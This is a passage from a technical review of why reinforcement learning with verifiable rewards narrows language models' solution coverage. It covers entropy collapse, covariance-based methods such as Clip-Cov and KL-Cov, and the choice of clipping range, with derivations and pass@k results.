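Zhou assumes the threshold rather than deriving it from GRPO, and says the actual outcome depends on the optimizer, the order of the data and the interaction between problems. Zhou's model also leaves out checker errors and problems with several kinds of correct solution. Its sharp cut-off fits some evidence poorly. For example, Yang's two AIME problems had the same starting success rate, but the trained model still solved only one of them. Zhou's model is best used to predict where losses should appear, but it cannot predict their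 size.

### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

A model can also lose some solutions to a problem it still solves. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about this in a simplified setting. The training procedure samples solutions from the base model once, gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones in that sample and 0 to everything else, and maximizes reward minus the same divergence penalty.

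The first result, selection bias, is that a correct solution with a higher base probability is at least as likely to become more probable as one with a lower base probability. This happens because training can reward only the solutions it has sampled. The second result, reinforcement bias, is that if training has found every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before.

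Suppose a model answers a problem with a common correct solution X with probability 0.09, a rare correct solution Y with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer with probability 0.90. Eight samples include X 53% of the time and Y 8% of the time. Suppose also that e<sup>1/β</sup> is 10.

| | X | Y | Any correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| After finding both | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.526 |
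| After finding only X | 0.497 | 0.006 | 0.503 |

If training finds both solutions, X gains much more probability than Y but remains nine times as likely as Y. If training finds only X, Y loses almost half its probability even though it is also correct. The change in balance between correct solutions therefore comes from selection bias in this setting.

The proofs cover a single round of sampling. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows in a toy experiment how the imbalance can grow over repeated rounds. Its model chooses from a short list of outputs, three of them correct. The correct output that starts out most likely appears in more samples and receives larger updates, until it holds most of the probability.

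Neither result shows that pass@k falls. In the last row of the table, Y has become rarer, but the model's chance of solving the problem has risen from 0.10 to 0.50. Coverage would fall only if other problems needed the same approach as Y and their success rates dropped as Y became rarer. Gai and colleagues do not model that interaction.

### Training on after accuracy stops rising

The most familiar of the proposed causes is simply too much training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* calls an update overtraining when it works on a problem whose contribution to the chosen metric can hardly rise any further. For pass@k, the value of a small increase in p is

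$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is 256 when p is 0, but only about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> when p is 1/8. The study concludes that once one of eight rollouts is correct, further updates on that problem cannot usefully raise pass@256. That is slightly too strong, because a model with a true success rate of 0.01 on a problem will sometimes get one of eight rollouts right, and its pass@256 is then only 0.92, which further updates could still raise.

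The formula shows that such updates can improve pass@k only slightly at large k. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set suggests that they also do harm. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Zhou's single-run control with early stopping gives similar evidence. Pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, but the loss in boundary pass@256 grew from 16 points to 39.

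The researchers also restricted updates to problems with a particular number of correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. This seems to contradict Zhou's control, in which excluding hard problems helped, but the two experiments used different rewards. In this study, a wrong rollout received −1 even when the whole group was wrong, so training made the sampled errors less likely and could leave more probability for other answers. Plain GRPO makes no reward-based update from such a group. Whether to train on hard problems therefore depends on what the algorithm does with groups that contain only wrong answers.

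Stopping early recovered only part of the lost coverage. The baseline was a method that gives correct rollouts less weight. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent.

| Model | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| 20 epochs, without problems with 6 or more of 8 correct | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
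| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Bayesian Boundary Gating, the study's own method, weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still rise, given its number of correct rollouts. In these runs, it gave about 67% of the weight to a problem with no correct rollouts and 23% to a problem with one, and it skipped problems with four or more. It produced the only trained model in the table that matched the base model on both benchmarks. Each method had only one training run, so the results suggest but do not establish that the method preserves coverage.

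### Losing the first step of an answer

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, ask where in an answer the loss occurs. (This Zhou is not the author of the boundary study.) They use Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution. Zhou and Li group the solutions by "entrance", meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The model's probability of solving a puzzle through an entrance is its probability of starting that way times its probability of then finishing correctly.

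They examined their own PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B and a public GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 150 and 135 puzzles with 320 samples each.

| Run and checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
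| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Zhou and Li measure losses relative to an early checkpoint because the PPO base model rarely produced an answer in the required format. The PPO run raised coverage from the base model's 0.228 to 0.385. The study therefore explains a loss that develops during training, which may not amount to narrowing as defined here.

Most of this loss occurred in the opening of the solutions, before the first operation. Across 1,530 valid solutions, the log-probability that the PPO model assigned to the opening fell by 4.50 per token between steps 25 and 275, compared with 0.28 per token for the rest. The per-token figures exaggerate the difference because the opening is short, but it still accounted for 8.5 of the 11.6 units of log-probability lost, or about 74%. The GRPO run showed a similar per-token contrast, with falls of 8.08 and 0.71.

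They then supplied an entrance, in the form "Let me try: 4 ×", and let the model continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, this raised the share of answers that reached a valid solution through the chosen entrance from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help at step 50, the share was 11.3%, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less often. In the GRPO run, supplying an entrance raised success through the chosen entrance from 10.4% to 18.8% but lowered success by any route from 43.4% to 35.4%.

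Some lost entrances were easier to recover than others. One group contained 28 entrances that the PPO model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Supplying these entrances led to a valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a wider set of 276 unused entrances.

Formatting may partly explain why the model lost whole puzzles. The PPO model solved 33 puzzles at step 50 that it failed to solve in 2,048 samples at step 275. At step 275, none of its original 320 answers to any of these puzzles was in a readable format. When prompted to try again after a failed attempt, without any arithmetic hint, it produced a valid solution 11.7% of the time. Adding a suitable entrance raised this to 22.7%.

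Zhou and Li tried to reopen lost entrances without retraining by averaging the parameters of layers 20 to 28 from the step-50 and step-275 checkpoints. On 100 puzzles with 64 samples each, this parameter interpolation raised the share of valid solutions found from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305, which could be due to chance. Drawing half the samples from each checkpoint raised the share further, to 0.211, but reduced pass@1 to 0.161. Asking the model for a different method raised the share only to 0.125. The share is based on distinct solutions, so it does not measure how many more puzzles interpolation would solve at large k.

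The link between varied first calculations and coverage is weaker on ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, RLVR reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30% in a 7B Qwen2.5 model, while pass@64 rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.760. In a 14B Qwen2.5 model, entropy fell by 41% and pass@64 stayed at 0.774. First calculations can therefore become less varied without reducing coverage up to k = 64.

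### Matching the remedy to the cause

The easiest checks use data that a training run already produces. Reading the model's answers to lost problems can reveal formatting failures, and evaluating saved checkpoints shows when coverage began to fall. Giving the model alternative first steps takes more work but needs no new training.

| Finding | Remedy it favours | Evidence against that choice |
|---|---|---|
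| Answers to lost problems are unreadable or cut off | Correct the format or raise the length limit | Coverage stays low after the correction |
| Losses fall mainly on boundary problems whose training groups contain few successes | Anchor those problems to the base model, or sample larger groups | Losses are as common among reachable problems |
| The model solves the same problems in fewer ways | Reward rare correct solutions, as differential smoothing does | Pass@k at large k is stable and users need only one solution |
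| Pass@256 falls after pass@1 has levelled off | Stop earlier, or skip problems the model already solves | Most of the loss comes while pass@1 is still rising |
| Supplied first steps lead to correct answers that the model no longer finds | Interpolate with an earlier checkpoint, or vary the first steps | The model fails even with the first step supplied |
| Entropy falls sharply at a small number of tokens | Restrain the updates on those tokens | Coverage falls without a matching fall in entropy |

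Using larger groups is an inefficient way to find very rare solutions. At a success rate of 0.01, increasing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts lowers the share of groups without a correct rollout from 92.3% to 72.5%. Lowering that share to 50% takes 69 rollouts per group.

Another option is to start RLVR from a model that can already solve each problem in several ways. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to four written solutions per Countdown puzzle. The fine-tuned model had a higher pass@256 than the final GRPO model (0.916 against 0.621) but a lower pass@1 (0.333 against 0.429). Starting from a broader model did not by itself prevent entropy collapse. When they trained this model with GRPO for 500 steps, its entropy averaged only 0.085 over the last 100.

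## Restraining the tokens that drive entropy down

When entropy falls sharply at a small number of tokens, one remedy is to restrain the updates on those tokens only. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways of doing this, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. It also proposes a formula linking accuracy to entropy and an explanation of why entropy falls.

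### A formula linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on mathematics and code. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The runs had no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the base model. Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the drop in entropy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

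Within each run, one curve described the relation well:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve for Qwen2.5 models using only the first 36 training steps, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

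Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a on accuracy. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 33.6% at an entropy of 0.6, 49.0% at 0.05, and at most 50%. Once entropy falls to 0.05, further training can add only one percentage point. Three algorithms followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, so the constants seem to depend on the model and the training data. Cui and colleagues conclude that the ceiling comes from the loss of entropy, not from reinforcement learning as such, and that a method that keeps entropy up could exceed it.

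This is a ceiling on accuracy. It would also apply to coverage only if entropy reached exactly zero, because the model would then give the same answer every time and pass@k would equal pass@1. Trained models are far from that point. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain GRPO until its entropy was 0.018 per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, that adds up to about 18, equivalent to a uniform choice among tens of millions of answers. Many of those would differ only in wording, but the model's pass@64 averaged 71.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with an accuracy of 45.0%.

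### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

The explanation, which Cui and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Jiacai Liu, considers a single position in an answer. The model gives each possible token a a score z<sub>a</sub>, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

An update changes each logit by a small amount Δz<sub>a</sub>. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the sensitivity of entropy to that logit:

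$$\Delta H \approx \sum_a \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}\,\Delta z_a$$

Raising one logit makes its token more likely and all the others less likely, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Working this through the definition of entropy gives the sensitivity, a step that *CE-GPPO* writes out:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\Big(\log\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}[\log\pi(b)]\Big)$$

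The expectation on the right equals −H. Substituting the sensitivity into the sum produces the definition of a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. A basic policy-gradient update with learning rate η changes the logit of token a by Δz<sub>a</sub> = η π(a) A(a), where A(a) is the advantage of choosing a. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output probabilities, changes it by Δz<sub>a</sub> = η A(a). In both cases, a positive advantage raises the logit.

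Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the exact result of raising one logit by 0.5.

| Logit raised | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.613 | |
| Likely token | 0.87, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.464 | −0.149 |
| Middle token | 0.73, 0.23, 0.05 | 0.707 | +0.094 |
| Rare token | 0.77, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.680 | +0.067 |

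Rewarding a token lowers entropy only if its probability is above e<sup>−H</sup>, which is 0.54 in this example. Penalties have the opposite effect, so punishing unlikely tokens also narrows the distribution. Lowering the rare token's logit by 0.5, for instance, reduces entropy to 0.561.

Entropy falls during most runs because high-probability tokens also tend to lead to right answers. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as a single choice. The covariance between an answer's probability and its correctness stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely matched the fall in entropy. It was also higher on easier problems, where the model's confidence better predicts correctness.

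The derivation assumes that every logit can move independently, but a language model's logits depend on shared parameters. It also leaves out clipping of the importance ratio, which *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found changes entropy by itself. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the covariance prediction and links them to clipping. The identity predicts the direction of a single unclipped update well, but it's less reliable for a whole run.

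### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Both methods give every token in a training batch a score based on the natural-gradient version of the result. For token i in a batch of N tokens,

$$c_i = \Big(\log\pi(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\log\pi(y_j)\Big)\Big(A_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}A_j\Big)$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the token and A<sub>i</sub> its advantage. The average of these scores is the covariance across the batch.

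Clip-Cov then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
2. Choose some of them at random, up to 0.02% of all tokens in the batch.
3. Remove the gradient of the chosen tokens, so that they contribute nothing to the update.
4. Treat the remaining tokens as in ordinary GRPO, including the usual clipping.

KL-Cov has no random step:

1. Rank all tokens by score.
2. Select the top 0.2% for a 7B model, or the top 0.02% for a 32B model.
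3. Add a penalty, with a coefficient of 1, on how far the model's probabilities for these tokens have moved since it sampled the batch.
4. Update the other tokens without a penalty and without clipping.

In a batch of a million tokens, Clip-Cov would remove at most 200, and KL-Cov at its 7B setting would penalize 2,000. Removing more tokens or raising the penalty keeps entropy higher. Cui and colleagues found that KL-Cov gave steadier entropy curves than Clip-Cov. *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the open-source training framework verl, provides KL-Cov scripts for both model sizes.

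KL-Cov penalizes divergence from the model that sampled the batch, not from the base model, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves in total. The penalty and its gradient are zero at the first update on a batch, so a training program that makes only one update per batch, rather than the eight that Cui and colleagues made, would get no benefit from KL-Cov.

A small fraction of tokens can strongly affect entropy because their scores are extreme. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, while the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.112. Those tokens contribute 0.002 × 3.112, or about 0.006, to the average. Without them, the average would be about −0.003, and by the same theory entropy would rise.

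The score follows the theory only loosely, because it compares tokens from different positions and problems, whereas the covariance identity compares alternatives at one position. This affects which tokens it selects. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about −H, so the first factor in the score cannot be much larger than H. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the largest possible advantage in a group of eight rollouts is about 2.65. At that entropy, a near-certain token in a correct answer scores at most about 0.97, just below Clip-Cov's lower threshold, while a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores 4.2.

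At such entropies, the highest-scoring tokens are therefore mostly unlikely tokens in wrong answers, not the likely tokens in right answers that usually serve as examples of the theory. Protecting these unlikely tokens also slows the loss of entropy, as the three-token example shows, but it does this by weakening the penalties on them. Cui and colleagues do not report what share of the selected tokens is of each kind.

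### Effects on accuracy

Cui and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, training on the DAPO mathematics dataset with 256 problems per batch and eight rollouts per problem. They compared the methods with plain GRPO and with GRPO using a higher upper clipping limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the unweighted mean of all seven test sets, including three the table omits.

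| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Omni-MATH | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 27.9 | 39.1 |
| 7B, higher clipping limit | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 29.1 | 41.1 |
| 32B, plain GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 35.2 | 45.2 |
| 32B, higher clipping limit | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 35.1 | 46.5 |
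| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 39.1 | 51.6 |

The averages printed in the paper differ from these means by up to 1.3 points, and in them KL-Cov scores higher than Clip-Cov at 7B, so it is unclear which method is better at that size. Both beat plain GRPO by 2 to 3 points at 7B and by 5 to 6 at 32B. Cui and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger at 32B because the larger model had more unused ability from pretraining. They give no figures for variation between runs, and two of the seven test sets have only 30 problems each.

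KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, and answers grew longer under KL-Cov. But the study reports no pass@k results for k above 1 and no base-model scores, so it cannot show whether either method preserves coverage.

### Later tests

Jin and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method, then drew 64 answers per problem from each trained model and the base model. The table shows how many of the 872 problems across five mathematics benchmarks each model solved, calculated from their pass@64 percentages. The last column gives pass@64 on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as length limits.

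| Model | Final entropy | Mean accuracy (%) | Problems solved in 64 samples | IF-Eval pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 20.4 | 707 | 80.5 |
| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 677 | 70.4 |
| Plain GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 732 | 72.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 725 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 709 | 68.4 |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9 | 708 | 69.5 |

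In the published averages over the five benchmarks, plain GRPO with four updates had a higher pass@64 than the base model, 71.3% against 68.4%, but it solved 30 fewer problems in total. It solved seven more on AIME 2025, which raised its score on that benchmark by 23 points, and 24 fewer on MATH500, which lowered its score there by only 5 points.

By the same count, KL-Cov solved two more problems than the base model and Clip-Cov solved 18 more. This is encouraging evidence that both methods preserve coverage at k = 64, though the results don't include k = 128 or more. The evidence that Clip-Cov raises coverage is weak because its lead is about 2 points from one training run, all models used a temperature of 1.0, and six of the 18 problems come from AIME 2025, which Jin and colleagues also used to choose checkpoints.

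Plain GRPO with one update per batch did at least as well, solving 732 problems. Jin and colleagues found that reusing each batch for more updates makes entropy fall faster, so reusing batches less is a simpler remedy to try first. Their random clipping removes the gradient from a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, without using covariance. It matched Clip-Cov on accuracy but solved 17 fewer problems, so the covariance score may help coverage, though one pair of runs is not enough to establish this.

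Outside mathematics, the results depended on the task. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, pass@64 rose from about 30% for the base model to between 33% and 35% in every run in the table. On IF-Eval, pass@64 fell by 8 to 12 points in every run, and Clip-Cov and KL-Cov lost slightly more than plain GRPO despite their higher entropy.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on 3B and 7B models. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B, and KL-Cov had the highest at 7B. On MATH500, the 7B KL-Cov model had a pass@64 of 94.0%, compared with 92.6% for DAPO, although DAPO had the best single-answer accuracy.

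The 7B Clip-Cov run broke down late in training. Its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and did not recover. Answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. When nearly all rollouts fail, GRPO has little reward signal. Clip-Cov cannot help because it only removes gradients, and the scores that would trigger it are also near zero. Answer length and format are therefore worth monitoring alongside entropy when using Clip-Cov.

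*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is more favourable to Clip-Cov. It describes training runs on one or a few GPUs, including several versions of a model trained to use a search engine. Entropy collapsed in the first version and grew out of control in the next two, and raising the clipping limit alone did not stabilize the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy swings shrank over time. Verma suggests Clip-Cov when entropy collapses and then explodes. These are one practitioner's case notes, so they carry less weight than the controlled comparisons.

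### Doubts about the formula

Cui and colleagues restrict their formula to runs without entropy control and note that studies with other models or training data found different patterns. A close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will usually fit some smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They adjusted an entropy bonus during training to hold entropy near its starting value of 0.37. The model's mean accuracy still rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, about the same as with plain GRPO, and its entropy finished at 0.31.

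Comparisons between methods also suggest that entropy is only weakly related to accuracy. GTPO, another method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7B model. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper clipping limit left entropy about 30 times as high as plain GRPO did, yet mean accuracy differed by only one point. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found both lower entropy and lower accuracy when they trained on 32 examples instead of 1,000. The formula can accommodate that result because its constants depend on the training data, but then entropy is a poor guide to accuracy unless the data stay the same.

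Entropy tracks pass@64 somewhat better than it tracks accuracy, but not well enough to replace measuring pass@64 directly. Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and pass@64 of 0.13 to 0.59 on the five mathematics benchmarks, and negative correlations on code and instruction following.

Cui and colleagues saw no relation between the entropy their methods maintained and the model's accuracy, and they leave open whether a best entropy value exists. Measuring pass@k on held-out problems is therefore a better way to set Clip-Cov's fraction or KL-Cov's penalty than aiming for a particular entropy.

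## Choosing the clipping range

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov have to score every token in a batch. Changing the clipping range, the limits on the importance ratio, is a simpler way to slow the loss of entropy. The two limits need not be equally far from 1, so the clipped ratio can be written as

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

The upper limit affects only tokens with a positive advantage, and the lower limit only tokens with a negative one.

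### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* introduced clip-higher, which raises ε<sub>high</sub> from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves ε<sub>low</sub> at 0.2, to let rare tokens grow more. Under the symmetric range, a token with probability 0.01 in a correct answer loses its gradient once it passes 0.012. Under the wider range, it keeps its gradient up to 0.0128. The upper limit has no effect on tokens that start above 0.83 under the symmetric range, or above 0.78 under the wider one, because they would need a probability above 1 to reach it. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

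The difference between 0.012 and 0.0128 is small, but it compounds because the limit resets with each batch of rollouts. If the token's probability rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the symmetric range and 16 under the wider one. The limit is only approximate in practice. Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but one large update can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens can move the probability further.

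DAPO keeps ε<sub>low</sub> unchanged because raising it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong answers towards zero, and the model would then stop sampling them.

They tested their changes on Qwen2.5-32B by adding them one at a time. Each score is the accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy (%) |
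|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally, whatever the answer's length | 42 |
| Replace problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher added two points, or about 0.6 of a problem. The order of the changes may have affected that figure, and the ablation doesn't report variation between runs. Clip-higher had a clearer effect on entropy, preventing the early collapse. The ablation has no pass@k results for k above 1, so it doesn't show whether clip-higher affected coverage.

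### What clipping does to entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* is consistent with DAPO's result, although its title seems to contradict it. In the title, "clip-high" means clipping at the upper limit. DAPO's clip-higher raises that limit, so less clipping happens there and entropy stays higher. "Clip-low" means clipping at the lower limit, which increases entropy, and a smaller ε<sub>low</sub> causes more of it. A developer can therefore keep entropy up by raising ε<sub>high</sub> or lowering ε<sub>low</sub>.

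The earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and an entropy of 0.613, shows both effects. Suppose training moves the rare token's probability to its limit and the other two keep their relative proportions.

| The rare token appears in | Limit | Probability at the limit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | ε<sub>high</sub> = 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.637 |
| A correct answer | ε<sub>high</sub> = 0.28 | 0.064 | 0.646 |
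| A wrong answer | ε<sub>low</sub> = 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.587 |
| A wrong answer | ε<sub>low</sub> = 0.15 | 0.0425 | 0.593 |

The general derivation starts from the slope of GRPO's clipped term with respect to the ratio ρ:

$$A + \max(-A,0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}] - \max(A,0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each correction cancels A when the ratio has passed the relevant limit. Using this slope in a natural-gradient update gives the approximate change in entropy at one position:

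$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,S] + p\,\mathbb{E}[\max(-A,0)\,S \mid \text{low}] - q\,\mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)\,S \mid \text{high}]\Big)$$

Here S = −log π(a) − H, which is positive for tokens less likely than e<sup>−H</sup>. The learning rate is η, and d is the expected number of times the sampling model reaches the position. p and q are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current model lies beyond the lower and upper limits, respectively. The first term is the covariance result from the previous section, and the other two come from clipping. If the tokens beyond the limits are mostly unlikely, S is usually positive for them, so clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

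Language models usually meet that condition because one token holds most of the probability at most positions. This dominant token cannot reach the upper limit and rarely reaches the lower one, so clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. The study proves the signs of both effects, with high probability, for a single update on one sampled token if the dominant token is likely enough. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its probability must be about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 99% before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. The remaining positions are more uncertain and probably contribute most of the entropy, so the argument also depends on experiments.

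One experiment assigned rewards at random, which made the first term zero on average and isolated the effect of clipping. With equal limits on both sides (0.2 for a Qwen and a Llama model, 0.1 for an OLMo model), entropy still fell in all three, so clipping at the upper limit had a stronger effect than clipping at the lower limit. In a model with random initial parameters, which has no dominant tokens, entropy barely changed.

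A second experiment used real rewards and the common AdamW optimizer. The researchers gave copies of a Qwen2.5-3B model the same first update, then varied only the clipping in the second. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and clipping at the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. These are the effects of one update, averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch.

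### Effects on pass@32

The same study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the DAPO mathematics dataset with each limit removed in turn. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC23, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Clipping range | Accuracy (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
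| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points without a clear change in accuracy. With only three runs of each kind, a t-test that treats them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%, a gain of between three and four problems. Without a lower limit, average pass@32 and average accuracy were both lower, which supports keeping ε<sub>low</sub> unchanged, as DAPO does.

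These results are comparisons with GRPO under a symmetric clipping range, and they include no scores for the base model. Pass@32 also tended to fall during training, though more slowly when entropy stayed higher. The results therefore cannot show that a wider range preserves coverage.

Another 15 runs used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with ε<sub>high</sub> varied from 0.2 to 0.3 and ε<sub>low</sub> from 0.1 to 0.3. Settings that left entropy higher generally had a higher pass@32, but accuracy showed no clear trend.

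### Why the range does nothing with one update per batch

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, reach a similar explanation by estimating how much each token's update changes entropy. Their estimate for a sampled token a is proportional to

$$-A\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)^2\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)$$

Adding up the positive and negative estimates separately gives what they call the entropy flow. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with plain GRPO, the negative total was much larger in magnitude than the positive total during the first 50 steps, and entropy fell from about 0.25 almost to zero. Under clip-higher, the estimates for tokens clipped at the upper limit had a positive total, so their updates would have raised entropy overall, while the estimates for tokens clipped at the lower limit had a negative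 total. Raising the upper limit therefore lets more entropy-increasing updates through.

The clipping range has no effect in strictly on-policy training, which makes one update per batch and then samples new rollouts. The updated model and the sampling model are identical when that update begins, so every importance ratio is 1. That lies inside any clipping range, and the slope of the objective is A. DAPO's runs make 16 updates per batch, so clipping can affect all but the first.

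Xu and colleagues found that entropy collapsed even with one update per batch. Their entropy curves for one and eight updates were almost the same. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, had found that one update left entropy more than six times as high as four did. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, because Xu and colleagues list a rate 2.83 times as high for their one-update methods as for their other methods.

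Their remedy for on-policy training is to reweight the updates directly. If I is the total of the entropy-increasing estimates and D the absolute total of the decreasing ones, they calculate

$$\lambda = \frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

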